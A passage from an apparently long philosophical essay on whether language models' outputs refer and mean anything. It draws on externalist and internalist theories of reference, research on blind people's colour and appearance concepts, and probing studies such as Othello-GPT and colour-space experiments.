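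This concession seems to matter more than Bender and Koller allow. A unit test is more text, and it is not obvious why a system that is good at finding patterns would need special equipment to discover how tests relate to programs. Novels and news reports contain something similar, since they often describe what a person wanted and then quote what she said, so ordinary text carries a good deal of information about communicative intents. Bender and Koller could answer that these descriptions are themselves only form, but then their argument would depend on whether descriptions can connect a system to the things described, rather than on what is missing from the data.

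Their prediction that such a system would fail has also held up poorly. When they gave the bear problem to GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, it answered "You're not going to get away with this!" Current models give sensible advice. However, most of them have also had post-training, in which people judge their answers, and Bender and Koller say that their argument doesn't apply to training data that go beyond form. It therefore applies most directly to base models, which haven't had post-training.

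The remaining claim is that a system could converse perfectly and still have no connection to coconuts. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) observes that the octopus case is strongest if content can come only from causal or informational relations to the world. But the octopus does have a causal relation to coconuts, because A handles them and types messages about them, which sends the pulses that the octopus picks up. Bender and Koller stress that the octopus could not pick out a coconut from a row of objects, but many people could not pick out an elm from a row of trees.

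### Words that come with a history

Mandelkern and Linzen (2024), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, argue that the octopus argument, applied to reference, relies on a wrong description of what a model receives. They compare two ways someone might come across the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". In the first, ants at a picnic happen to form these letters in the sand. In the second, a student called Luke sends the sentence in a text message. Luke has only just heard of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, from a very short article containing the same claim. The claim is false, because Gödel proved the theorem. Luke's message is still about Peano, but the ants' pattern isn't about anyone.

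Luke has never met Peano, and his only substantial belief about Peano is actually true of someone else. He can still refer to Peano despite his ignorance and error, as in Kripke's case of Gödel and Schmidt. Mandelkern and Linzen think Luke differs from the ants because he got the name from a community whose use of it goes back to Peano.

Suppose that engineers train a model on the same article, and it produces the same sentence. Mandelkern and Linzen point out that the article was more than a string of marks, because people had a history of using its words to refer. The history of the word "Peano", rather than its form, also determines whom Luke is talking about, and Luke doesn't have to know that history. So the fact that a model has only text doesn't show that its words refer to nothing.

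Experts can play a similar role. Putnam held that a community divides the work of language much as it divides other work. A few people know how to tell elms from beeches, and everyone else uses the words to refer to whatever those experts would call elms and beeches. Using a word with the meaning that one's community or its experts give it is called deference. If someone who knows nothing about trees points at an elm and says "This is a beech", she has said something false, so her word "beech" must already refer to beeches, even though nothing she knows distinguishes them from elms.

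Mandelkern and Linzen think that whether a model's words refer depends on whether the model belongs to our speech community the way Luke does. They take its ordinary-looking conversation as some evidence that it does, but they do not claim to have proved that its words refer. That evidence is rather weak, because the octopus also conversed normally for a while and Bender and Koller regard it as an impostor. Mandelkern and Linzen have a better reply to the worry that a speaker must be able to draw some inferences from a word, such as that an elm is a tree. Models should be able to learn such inferences, because they train on connections between words.

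They end with an imaginary person called Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber. His only contact with the outside is a screen that displays text and sends messages in response to his brainwaves. He gradually learns to use it and one day sends "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". Most people would probably say he has referred to Peano, which suggests that a speaker can refer to things without ever having perceived anything like them. But Izzy is human, and we readily suppose he has wants and intentions, especially if he also sends "Get me out of here!" His case therefore doesn't show that something with no intentions could refer to things.

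Mandelkern and Linzen's argument also helps answer Putnam, who dismissed the idea that his conversing machine was connected to apples through programmers who had seen some. A language model has a closer connection, because many thousands of people have written about apples, often with one in front of them, and their sentences changed the model's weights.

### What a word's history leaves open

Mandelkern and Linzen say that "water" on Earth refers to H₂O and not to XYZ because the history of our word involves H₂O. Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, replies that a word's history does not in general ground its reference. He relies on a theory that we can explain why one thing is so rather than another only by mentioning a difference between them. His example is paresis, a disease that only people with untreated syphilis develop. If José never had syphilis, untreated syphilis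 can explain why John has paresis and José does not. But only about one in ten untreated cases leads to paresis, so untreated syphilis can't explain why John developed the disease and another untreated patient didn't.

Ostertag then asks why "water" refers to H₂O rather than to oxygen. All water contains oxygen, so oxygen was present whenever someone used the word for a sample of H₂O. Both are part of the word's history, so that history cannot explain why the word refers to one and not the other.

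Ostertag considers whether deference to chemists would help. It might if chemists said "water" only in the presence of pure H₂O and never of pure oxygen. But they also ask for glasses of drinking water, and even at work they apply the word more or less strictly depending on the experiment. If everyone else defers only to some of the chemists' uses, we have to explain how people manage to defer to just those, and he doubts that we can do this without mentioning anyone's beliefs or abilities.

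Ostertag's argument, which resembles the disjunction problem about mental states, is a convincing objection to the view that a causal history is enough to give a word its reference in the first place. But a language model would only have to inherit the reference of "water". Whatever made the word refer to H₂O rather than oxygen had already done so when people wrote the training text, which Mandelkern and Linzen describe as having a history of referential use. For models, the argument therefore matters less than whether they can inherit reference, which Ostertag also doubts.

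Giosuè Baggio and Elliot Murphy reject the externalist starting point of Mandelkern and Linzen's argument. They favour internalism, the family of views on which a word gets its meaning from something inside the speaker's mind, such as the concept she associates with it. An internalist can agree that "Peano" has a history but deny that this history gives it a meaning. She then needs another explanation of why Luke seems to have said something about Peano and not Gödel. Internalists can still hold that language models' words have meaning. Piantadosi and Hill, for example, defend this claim with a broadly internalist theory that locates meaning in conceptual roles.

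### Intending to use a word as others do

Kripke required each new user of a name to intend to use it with the same reference as the person they learned it from. Ostertag thinks Mandelkern and Linzen pass over this condition too quickly. He agrees that models' outputs could refer if models had such intentions, or if reference does not require deference to earlier users, but he has doubts about both.

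Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, defend the most sweeping conclusion. In one of their examples, Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for a flying mammal and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment, so they naturally take her to mean that kind of bat. On their interpretation she has said something true, but most people would probably judge that she has said something false, which suggests that her intention determines what "bat" means in her sentence.

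Hattiangadi and Schoubye extend this to words that are not ambiguous. Any string of sounds could mean anything under some possible convention, so what a speaker's words mean depends on which convention she is following. "There is something in the boot" can be about a car in British English but not in Canadian English, and the speaker's intention determines which variety she is speaking. If a model has no intentions, they argue, nothing determines which convention its words follow. Its outputs then have only what they call ersatz meaning, which readers supply by pretending that a competent speaker wrote them. They add that this pretence is often worthwhile, because people learn true things from it.

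The intention they require is modest. Sita needs only a concept of the flying animal and a thought containing it that leads her to say "bat"; she doesn't have to think about conventions. Mandelkern and Linzen likewise accept that reference may require an implicit intention like a small child's, and they warn against holding models to a higher standard than children. So the two sides disagree mainly about whether models can meet this condition.

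Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that a model represents "bat" by the same vector, or list of numbers, whichever kind of bat the text is about. The word does enter the network as the same vector each time, but later layers revise that vector based on the surrounding words. Mandelkern and Linzen cite a 2019 study of Google's language model BERT, in which Andy Coenen and colleagues found that the revised vectors of an ambiguous word formed separate clusters for its different senses. So a model's internal states can differ according to which sense of a word is in use, which Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny.

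Hattiangadi and Schoubye also argue that engineers train a model only to predict tokens, so if it intends anything, it intends to predict tokens. This does not follow, because natural selection favoured our ancestors for leaving descendants, yet people intend many other things. They also observe that the same kind of network can learn from brain scans or protein structures, but this is not decisive either, since nerve cells use similar signals for sight and hearing. Hattiangadi and Schoubye have therefore not ruled out that models have intentions, though none of this shows that they do.

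Other philosophers think something else can replace the model's intention. Steffen Koch argues that names in a model's output inherit their reference through chains of the kind Kripke described. Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, reports that Koch makes this claim for proper names and for what he calls paradigm terms. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* quotes Koch's reason, which is that engineers build models to pick up words and keep using them as the training texts do. On this view, the model's design keeps later uses of a name in line with earlier ones, as Luke's intention does.

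*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* objects that training texts give a model only data about which words tend to follow which. Someone can count how often "and" occurs in philosophy books without knowing that Kant was saying anything. The article supports this by quoting ChatGPT's explanations of how it works, but these are poor evidence because a chatbot's answers about itself mostly repeat published descriptions. The comparison with counting is also misleading, because a model can use what it has learned to answer a question about Kant, which nobody could do with a count of "and".

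The article still concludes that ChatGPT's outputs can be true or false, because its designers intended it to produce true and relevant sentences. A thermostat that displays the right temperature displays a truth, although it intends nothing. Similarly, a name with several bearers can refer to the right one without any intention at the moment of use. A bank's computer can send a message to "Samuel" that refers to a father and not to the son of the same name who shares his email account, even though nobody at the bank is thinking of either man. The father meant himself when he filled in a form, and the bank's system preserved the connection between him and the name.

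Jessica Pepp goes further and holds that reference in a model's output requires no intention. Emma Borg allows that a model's words have meaning by deference to human speakers, but denies that the model has original aboutness, the kind that does not derive from anyone else's. Both positions resemble the way we treat copies. If a page of a biography blows into a faulty photocopier and is copied by accident, the name "Shakespeare" on the copy still refers to the poet. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that photocopies have meaning, because a good copier preserves the meaning of the original, but they deny that a language model does the same.

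### A library that invents names

The photocopier example comes from *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024), which examines how much of a model's output this kind of copying could explain. The psychologist Alison Gopnik regards language models as a cultural technology, like a printing press or a library, that passes on what people have written. Lederman and Mahowald call their version of this view "bibliotechnism". They say that when a biographer writes "Shakespeare", the name has basic reference, which only a being with beliefs, desires and intentions can produce. The name on a photocopy has derivative reference, which depends on the biographer's. If models are like libraries, all the reference in their outputs must be derivative.

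One difficulty is that models write sentences nobody has written before. Lederman and Mahowald approach it through much simpler programs. One copies words at random from a large collection of text. Each word keeps its reference, but they judge that if the program happened to produce "Shakespeare was born in 1564", the sentence as a whole would mean nothing. Another program takes a sentence from the collection and replaces the name in it with a different one. It might produce "Barack Obama was born in 1564", which is new and false but meaningful, because the program preserves the structure of the original sentence.

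Grammar alone does not make a sentence meaningful, as they show with "You apply the toy and serve fighter hair into the blackmail". They propose that a model's new sentences are meaningful because the model is sensitive to whether its training text is intelligible. It produces more intelligible text when trained on intelligible text, and would presumably produce gibberish if trained on gibberish.

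Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that a model is sensitive only to statistical patterns. Imagine a community whose language has the same grammar as English but quite different meanings, and whose texts contain the same strings of words as English texts. A model trained on those texts would have the same weights and outputs as one trained on English, so they conclude that intelligibility made no difference to the model. But the community's texts are still intelligible to the people who wrote them. Their meaning is different, and a photocopier would also make the same copies despite that difference. If the example showed that models don't preserve meaning, it would also show that photocopiers don't, but Hattiangadi and Schoubye think photocopiers do. An externalist can say that each model's words mean what they mean in the community that wrote its training text, just as "water" refers to different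 liquids on Earth and Twin Earth.

Lederman and Mahowald think the library view faces a more serious problem, which they call novel reference. They asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, invent a name for that person and state true facts about them. It described a "Marion Starlight" who wrote a pamphlet against the French monarchy, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and died in the reaction that ended the Terror. They take the name to refer to Robespierre. Presumably nobody had used it for him before, so the name can't have inherited this reference from the training text.

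Even if "Marion Starlight" is short for the description around it, as "Neptune" was for Le Verrier, and that description consists of old words with inherited reference, the description also fits Saint-Just, who sat on the Committee and went to the guillotine with Robespierre. If the name refers to Robespierre alone, something besides the printed description must make it do so, perhaps whatever would lead the model to say yes if someone guessed "Robespierre" and no if someone guessed "Saint-Just".

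Lederman and Mahowald's other example avoids this complication. Suppose a model makes a new picture out of typed characters, gives one part of it a made-up name and then uses the name to describe the picture. That part did not exist until the model produced it, so no earlier writer can have referred to it. Lederman and Mahowald did not test this systematically. They assume that models can do it and ask what would follow.

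A defender of the library view has to find human intentions somewhere else, and they consider four places:

| Whose intentions | Lederman and Mahowald's reply |
|---|---|
| People who rate answers in post-training | Models without this training would probably do the task well enough for their words to have an equal claim to meaning |
| The model's creators | One team might build a model as a chatbot and another build the same model only to measure how probable sentences are, yet the same output should be meaningful in both cases |
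| The user who writes the prompt | A random process could generate the same prompt by chance, and the new name would still seem to refer |
| The reader | A reader could understand the same words if the wind had formed them in sand, where they would mean nothing |

The reply about creators also counts against the appeal to design, though not conclusively. Someone who thinks design fixes reference could accept that the two teams' models differ, much as a mark can be a letter in one code and a decoration elsewhere. Lederman and Mahowald consider the reader's intentions the most promising option and offer only a preliminary objection to it.

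Lederman and Mahowald suggest that the model intends the new name to apply to a certain part of the picture. This hypothesis is simple, and it predicts how the model would answer further questions that use the name. On an interpretationist theory of mind, a system has intentions if attributing them explains its behaviour well, so success at the task would be evidence that models have intentions. Lederman and Mahowald argue that anyone who gives this theory some credence should become more confident that models have beliefs, desires and intentions, though they don't claim to have established the theory.

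Pepp's view that reference needs no intention suggests a different solution, in which the name refers because of how the model came to produce it. This has some promise for the picture, because a picture made of typed characters is itself text and becomes part of the model's input once the model has produced it. The causal path from the picture to the name doesn't run through anyone else's words. This is one of the few cases in which a text-only model has direct contact with the thing it names.

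A causal path alone does not determine which part of the picture the name stands for, since the whole picture is in the input. Lederman and Mahowald can say that the name stands for the part the model intends. Someone who doesn't appeal to intentions could point to the model's later behaviour. When asked to enlarge the named part, for example, the model changes those characters and leaves the others alone. But on an interpretationist theory, such behaviour is what justifies attributing an intention. The two solutions may therefore agree about what the model does and disagree about whether that counts as intending something. They would differ more clearly if having an intention required more than a pattern of behaviour.

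### Words that refer and thinkers that refer

A photocopier can produce an inscription that refers to Shakespeare, but the photocopier doesn't refer to him or have thoughts about him. Lederman and Mahowald insist on this distinction, and Mandelkern and Linzen argue only about the words a model produces. Even if that argument succeeds, the octopus's word "coconut" could refer to coconuts without the octopus having any idea what they are. Much of Bender and Koller's case would still stand, because they were mainly concerned with what a system can learn and understand.

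People can also say things whose meaning they don't fully grasp. In another example from Hattiangadi and Schoubye, Sita overhears someone say that a bat is stuck in the window, but she doesn't know which kind of bat the speaker meant. When she later reports that someone said a bat is stuck in the window, her report is about whichever kind that speaker had in mind, so she passes on a definite claim without knowing which one it is.

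Deference usually gives a person more than this. Someone who cannot tell elms from beeches can still wonder whether the tree in her garden is an elm, and this thought is about elms. But she already has thoughts about trees and gardens, and she knows that other people can settle the question. The word "elm" extends what she can think about. Her case does not show that words could do the same for a system that had no thoughts to begin with. This seems to be the sceptic's strongest remaining point, but it assumes that models have no thoughts, so it cannot prove that they have none.

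Whether a model's internal states are about anything is therefore a further question. On some causal theories, inheriting a word is not enough. Rhee reports that Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière set two conditions: the state must stand in a suitable causal and informational relation to what it represents, and a process of selection must have given it the function of carrying that information. Text can plausibly satisfy the first condition, because if a state responds reliably to passages about Peano, a causal path runs from Peano to that state through the people who wrote about him. Whether the second is met depends on what training selects for. Rhee adds that a chain of use does not explain how a model applies a name correctly in context, for example by distinguishing Paris in France from Paris in Texas. A model's word "Paris" could have the right history even if nothing inside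 the model distinguished the two cities, so we need evidence about what the model has learned to tell whether it represents either of them.

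## What people know about senses they lack

Psychologists can study what vision contributes to concepts such as RED by comparing sighted people with people born blind, who grow up in the same households and speak the same language. The comparison is imperfect because blindness also changes how the brain develops. *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* reports that in people born blind, the occipital lobe, which mainly serves vision in everyone else, responds to language.

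John Locke, like Hume, thought that no explanation could make a blind person understand colour. Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, retell his example of someone who learns that marigolds are yellow and can repeat this, but may believe that "yellow" refers to the flower's texture. If Locke was right, blind people should know some memorised phrases about colour but be unable to answer questions that go beyond them. If language can supply the missing connection, they should also know how colours are related to each other and be able to use this knowledge to answer new questions.

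Neither side expects a person born blind to know what red looks like, so these studies can show how much of the concept RED she has without that experience, but not that she fully grasps it.

### Colour words without colour

In 1985 the psychologists Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman described a blind child called Kelli. When someone told her to "look up", she raised her hands, whereas blindfolded sighted children raised their faces. For Kelli, looking meant exploring with her hands, but she didn't suppose that everyone looks this way. At four she knew that colour is a property of physical things and that people can perceive it only with their eyes, so she had not made the mistake about texture that Locke described. She also knew that her dog was golden and that milk is white.

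Adults born blind also make fine distinctions among words for seeing and for light. Bedny and colleagues (2019) asked blind and sighted people to judge how similar such verbs are in meaning, and the two groups gave similar answers. Both treated staring as intense and prolonged and peeking as brief, and both distinguished an intense flash from a steady, weaker glow.

Researchers often turn judgements of how similar colours are into a map on which similar colours lie close together. *How do blind people know that blue is cold?* (van Paridon, Liu and Lupyan, 2021) summarises several such studies. Roger Shepard and Lynn Cooper found in 1992 that blind participants could tell warm colours from cool ones. Armin Saysani and colleagues found in 2018, as Gloria Marmor had in 1978, that some blind people's judgements produce a map resembling the colour wheel.

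In 2021 Saysani and colleagues asked 12 people born blind and 20 sighted people to rate nine colour words on 17 scales, such as cold to hot and unripe to ripe. Some blind participants answered very much as sighted people did, but others did not. The blind group also agreed less among themselves, scoring 0.35 on a measure of agreement with a maximum of 1, compared with 0.49 for the sighted group.

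These scales matter for the problem about the circle of hues, where a thinker who knew only the similarities could not tell which label went with which hue. Blind people know more than the similarities, because they also associate red with heat, which they can feel, and yellow with ripeness, which they can taste and smell. These associations don't tell them what red looks like, but they connect some of the colour words on the circle to things blind people perceive.

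People can also know an object's colour without using it to classify the object. Andrew Connolly and colleagues reported in 2007 that most of their blind participants could name the colours of fruits and vegetables. But according to *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations*, they didn't use colour when they sorted them into groups. A blind person may know that bananas are yellow but not think of them as any more like lemons for that reason. On a theory that explains content by conceptual role, this is a real difference between her concept BANANA and a sighted person's, although both are about bananas.

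### Elephants with fur

Kim, Elli and Bedny tested what 20 adults born blind and two groups of sighted adults, of 20 and 35 people, knew about how animals look. In the main task, participants sorted cards with the names of 30 animals, in Braille or print, into piles by shape, then by skin texture and then by colour. The researchers also scored how easily sighted people could put each feature into words, with a higher score when people described their piles using the same few words.

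| Feature | Correlation between blind and sighted sorting | How easily sighted people described it |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.81 | 0.11 |
| Skin texture | 0.77 | 0.17 |
| Colour | 0.35 | 0.47 |

Blind and sighted participants agreed least about the animals' colour. Sighted participants consistently grouped polar bears, sheep and swans together as white animals, but blind participants formed no such groups. If blind people learned about appearances mainly from descriptions, the two groups should have agreed most about colour, because it is the easiest feature to describe.

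The blind participants' mistakes suggest that they infer an animal's covering from the kind of animal it is. When asked whether animals have skin, scales, feathers or fur, 30% of them said that elephants have fur and 50% said that hippos do, while almost all the sighted participants said skin. Probably no one had told them that hippos are furry, but hippos are mammals, and most mammals have fur. Similarly, 55% of the blind participants said that sharks have scales, as one would expect of a fish, compared with 20% of the sighted participants. Sharks do have scales, but they are too fine to see easily, so the blind participants were right more often.

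In another task, participants chose which of three animals had the most different shape. Given a parrot, an ostrich and a giraffe, 65% of sighted participants chose the parrot, presumably because the other two have long necks and legs, while 63% of blind participants chose the giraffe, the only one that isn't a bird. Kim and colleagues conclude that blind people mostly infer what an animal looks like from the kind of animal it is. Such inference works well for shape and texture but poorly for colour, because very different animals, such as polar bears and swans, can be the same colour.

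The argument from the table has a gap, because sighted people may rarely mention a feature even when they could easily describe it. Kim and colleagues considered this possibility but knew of no evidence for it. In a reply, Ostarek, van Paridon and Montero-Melis (2019) analysed a large body of text and argued that sighted people's language gives little help in learning the usual colours of animals. If so, the low agreement about colour shows only that blind people had few descriptions to learn from, and they might still learn from descriptions when they hear them. Evidently they sometimes do, since most blind people know that school buses are yellow, which nobody could infer from what a bus is for. But the reply does not explain the mistaken answers that hippos are furry, which are better evidence for inference than the table is.

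Locke thought a blind person could learn the shape of a statue from a description, because she had felt shapes, but could not learn its colour. Kim and colleagues admit that their results don't completely rule out his view.

### Learning that blue is cold

Gary Lupyan and his colleagues emphasise a source that requires neither explicit statements nor reasoning about kinds. They used word embeddings, in which a program represents each word as a list of numbers based on the words that occur near it in a collection of text. Words that people use in similar contexts get similar lists. To find where a colour falls between cold and hot, they calculated

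position of blue = cos(hot − cold, blue)

where each word stands for its list of numbers. The result lies between −1 and 1, and a lower value places blue nearer to cold. The program has no information about temperature or light except how people use words.

These positions predicted the ratings that Saysani and colleagues collected. With embeddings trained on fiction, an increase of one standard deviation in a colour's position was associated with an increase of 0.68 standard deviations in sighted people's ratings and 0.46 in blind people's. Fiction predicted the ratings better than a much larger collection of web text. van Paridon and colleagues suspect this is because novels contain many expressions like "turning blue with cold" or "green with jealousy".

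However, van Paridon and Lupyan, in *Implicit communication of word meaning through co-occurrence*, found that such direct pairings hardly matter. When they removed every sentence containing both a colour word and a word from one of the scales, the predictions were as good as before. They then asked 100 sighted students for a word that linked each pair, such as "ice" for blue and cold, and removed the sentences containing the common answers, which made the predictions much worse. This was probably not because so much text was lost, since removing 31% of the text in this test did more damage than removing 80% in another. The program seems to have connected "blue" with "cold" because both occur with words like "ice", though rarely in the same sentence as each other.

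This shows that word use contains the information, but not that blind people acquire it the same way. One result counts slightly against the idea that people learn these associations from reading. Among 100 students, those who read more fiction did not give ratings closer to those of the program trained on fiction. The researchers suggest that the students shared so much language and culture that extra reading made no difference.

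### Why two bananas match

In *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults*, Kim, Aheimer and colleagues (2021) asked blind and sighted people what colour things usually are and how likely two things of the same kind are to match. The blind participants knew fewer of the colours, and only half of them called bananas yellow, compared with all the sighted participants. But both groups thought that two bananas or two stop signs were more likely to be the same colour than two cars, since the colour of a stop sign serves a purpose, while people choose the colour of a car to suit themselves. An association between "yellow" and "banana" would not tell anyone whether two bananas are likely to match, or why.

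Both groups also gave similar explanations, mentioning growth or evolution for natural things and people's needs and tastes for manufactured ones. Trott reports in *Humans, LLMs, and the symbol grounding problem (pt. 2)* that nearly all the sighted participants said polar bears' white fur hides them in the snow, while some blind participants said the bears are black to absorb heat. Those blind participants were wrong about the fur, but they understood that colour affects how much heat a thing absorbs and that an animal's colour can help it survive.

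The participants reasoned in the same way about objects that the researchers had invented. Because the objects and their names were new, participants could not have relied on memorised statements about the objects' colours or on associations with their names. They may have generalised from familiar objects, but to do that they had to know which similarities matter for colour. These answers are the strongest evidence that blind people have something like a theory of colour.

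Hauptman, Keil and colleagues extended this work in *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories* (2025) by asking 19 adults born blind and 59 sighted adults how many colours various manufactured objects were likely to have. The objects came in 30 pairs of similar shape, such as a fairy tale book and an instruction manual, and having many colours is useful for only one object in each pair. Both groups estimated more colours for that object, by an equally large margin. The blind participants' estimates correlated at 0.82 with another group's ratings of how useful many colours would be for each object. One blind participant explained that fairy tale books are for children and that "colors grab a kid's attention".

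These results fit the view that people work out an object's colours from its purpose, but they are less decisive than the results for made-up objects. People often describe children's books as colourful, so a learner could pick up the difference from word use. A text-only version of GPT-4 made the same distinction. A blind participant might also have thought of her explanation only after answering.

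The two research groups' accounts are compatible, and each suits a different kind of knowledge. People can associate blue with cold without having a theory, and word statistics predict this association well. They don't explain as well why someone who thinks polar bears are black can say what the color is for. A blind person could learn from patterns of word use that polar bears live in the Arctic, and then reason about their fur.

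### Colour knowledge in the brain

In sighted people, thinking about the colour of a rose activates areas on the underside of the brain that also respond when they see colours. *Object knowledge representation in the human visual cortex* notes that the classic patients who no longer knew what colour things are had damage that included this region. Barsalou's theory of perceptual symbols predicts this.

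In 2020, Xiaoying Wang, Yanchao Bi and colleagues scanned sighted people and blind people who had never seen colour to find where the brain stores knowledge about colour. They looked for areas where things of similar colours produced similar patterns of activity. In sighted people, they found these patterns in visual areas and in a part of the left temporal lobe near areas that process language. In blind people, they found them in the same part of the temporal lobe. Sighted people therefore seem to store what they know about colour in two forms, and blind people in only one.

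If this is correct, seeing colours changes the form in which people store their knowledge of colour, but people can have that knowledge without storing it visually. This supports weak concept empiricism for colour and counts against the strong view, since even sighted people appear to have a representation of colour that is not visual. The evidence is indirect, however, because a pattern of activity that reflects similarities in colour might accompany a person's thoughts about colour without being the representation she uses to think them.

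*Early Production of Imperceptible Words by Infants and Toddlers* describes other scans, by Ella Striem-Amit and colleagues, in which blind adults' brains responded differently to "rainbow" than to "freedom", which is abstract, or to "rain", which a blind person can feel and hear. These results suggest that blind people's concepts of visual things, such as RAINBOW, differ both from their abstract concepts and from their concepts of things they have perceived.

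### Shapes seen for the first time

In 1688 William Molyneux asked Locke whether a man born blind, who had learned to tell a cube from a sphere by touch, could tell them apart by sight alone if he suddenly became able to see. Molyneux and Locke both thought he could not. Surgeons have been able to remove cataracts from people born blind since the eighteenth century, but careful tests of the question are recent.

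Richard Held, Pawan Sinha and colleagues tested five patients in India, aged 8 to 17, soon after surgery gave them useful sight. Each patient examined an object and then had to pick it out from a pair. The patients did well when they used sight both times, so they could see the shapes clearly enough. They also did well when they used touch both times. But when they felt the object first and then had to choose by sight, they did little better than guessing. According to *Emulating sensation by bridging neuromorphic computing and multisensory integration*, they could not relate what they saw to the objects they knew from touch. Some improved greatly within days.

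This qualifies the agreement about animal shapes in the sorting task. A blind person may know that a giraffe has a long neck and still not recognise one on first gaining sight. Yet it would be strange to say that the patients had no concept of the shapes they had been handling for years. They couldn't at first apply the concept through a new sense, but they quickly learned to. So a thinker can have a concept of something she cannot recognise through a particular sense. This is weaker support for the view that Bender and Koller's octopus has a concept of coconuts, because the patients had felt the objects, while the octopus has had no contact with coconuts through any sense.

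### What blindness leaves in place

*Memory and Representation of Vision-Related Verbs in Early Blind Individuals* explains that researchers call properties such as size and shape "remappable" because people who can't see them can learn them by touch. Colour can't be learned by touch, so it is the best test of what people can know about a sense they lack. But a blind person learns about colour with the help of many concepts she acquired through her other senses, such as heat, fruit and other people.

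Whether people can touch something also seems to affect how detailed their knowledge of it is. In a 2025 study, *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences*, blind and sighted people expressed the meanings of words in silent gestures and listed features of the things named. The two groups shared much of their knowledge. Blind people gestured as often as sighted people for objects one can handle, but less often for animals and large objects. The differences in detail were greatest for animals.

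Helen Keller lost her sight and hearing through an illness at nineteen months, when she had already begun to learn words. Anne Sullivan later taught her language by spelling words into her hand. In Keller's account, she first understood that words name things when Sullivan spelled "water" into one hand while water from a pump ran over the other. Her case shows that a person can learn language mainly through touch, but it is not evidence that someone could learn a first language without any senses.

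No known person has lacked every sense from birth, and it is hard to see how anyone could find out what such a person was thinking. So research on blindness can show which concepts people can acquire without sight, but not whether thinking requires any senses at all. It also can't show how much a learner could get from language alone, because every participant already knew a great deal about the world before learning what "yellow" means.

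## What models trained on text learn about the perceptible world

A text-only model lacks the other senses that help a blind person learn what "yellow" means. It is also easier to examine than a brain, because researchers can record or change its activations. These are long lists of numbers that each layer passes to later layers as the model processes a sentence.

### Probes and interventions

A good language model predicts "are" rather than "is" after the words "The keys to the cabinet", although the nearest noun is singular. The model may be tracking whether the subject is singular or plural. Millière and Buckner use this hypothesis to explain how researchers test such claims.

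They begin by training a probe, a small classifier that is separate from the model. They collect the activations for many sentences, label each sentence by whether its subject is singular or plural, and train the probe to predict the label from the activations alone. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b

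The probe classifies the subject as plural if the score is above zero. If it also classifies new sentences correctly, the activations contain information about grammatical number. Researchers prefer simple probes because a complicated one might compute grammatical number from activations that recorded only which words were in the sentence.

A successful probe shows only a correlation, and the model may not use the information that the probe finds in its activations. To test whether it does, researchers change the activations so that the probe would classify a plural subject as singular, leaving other information alone as far as possible. If the model now predicts "is" instead of "are", it was using the information. In 2022 Karim Lasri and colleagues erased the information about grammatical number from a model's activations, and the model got worse at choosing the right form of the verb. Activity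 that passes both tests may still not be a representation, because a representation also requires a standard by which it can be incorrect.

### A network that learned only from lists of moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. When a player traps a line of her opponent's discs between two of her own, she flips them to her colour, and every move must trap at least one disc. A disc can therefore change colour many times, and a written record of the moves, such as F5 D6 C3, does not include the discs' colours.

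In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move from such records, without giving it the rules or a description of the board. It learned to make legal moves almost every time. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that there are far too many possible positions for it to have memorised them.

The team then trained probes to predict from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty, and the probes were wrong only 1.7% of the time. These probes were small neural networks, and linear ones did much worse, so the probes may have been computing part of the board state themselves. Later that year Neel Nanda and colleagues found that linear probes succeed when trained to distinguish the discs of the player about to move from those of the opponent. Othello-GPT predicts both players' moves, so this distinction is more useful to it than black and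 white.

When Kenneth Li's team changed Othello-GPT's activations so that a probe would classify a white disc as black, the model's predictions changed to moves that would be legal on the altered board. This worked even for positions that no legal game could reach, so the model was not just recalling games from its training.

Other researchers doubt that Othello-GPT has a single coherent model of the board. Millière and Buckner describe later work suggesting that it relies on a "bag of heuristics", combining the results of many local rules that sometimes conflict. One rule might cover only a few neighbouring squares, for instance, and fail in an unusual position. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, who all worked on Othello-GPT, accept much of this in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025). They think the network has an internal map of the board but also uses brittle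 shortcuts, so the map explains only part of its behaviour.

Whichever description is right, a network trained only on records of moves acquired usable information about the state of the board, which the records never mention. This counts against the view that a system trained on strings of symbols can learn only which symbols tend to follow which. But Othello is an unusually favourable case because the moves completely determine the board, whereas a newspaper report doesn't completely determine the scene it describes.

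### Colours and directions

Mostafa Abdou and colleagues asked in 2021 whether language models arrange colour words as people see colours. They measured the distances between coloured chips in CIELAB, a system in which the distance between two colours approximates how different they look. They compared these with the distances between the vectors that text-trained models such as BERT had for the colours' names. The two arrangements matched significantly, and matched better for warm colours than for cool ones. The match also depended partly on how people use the words, such as whether a colour word often occurs in fixed phrases.

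The researchers, unlike the models, knew which word went with which chip. As in the example of the circle of hues, a thinker who knows only how similar colours are to one another may be unable to tell which is which. In 2022, Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick tested how much help a text-trained model needs to connect words to colours and directions. They gave models a few colour names paired with codes for the amounts of red, green and blue, then tested them on other colours. For directions, they typed out a small grid with a marked position, showed the model which position was "left", and tested whether it could apply "right". The smaller models mostly failed, but the largest version of GPT-3 often succeeded with words not in the examples.

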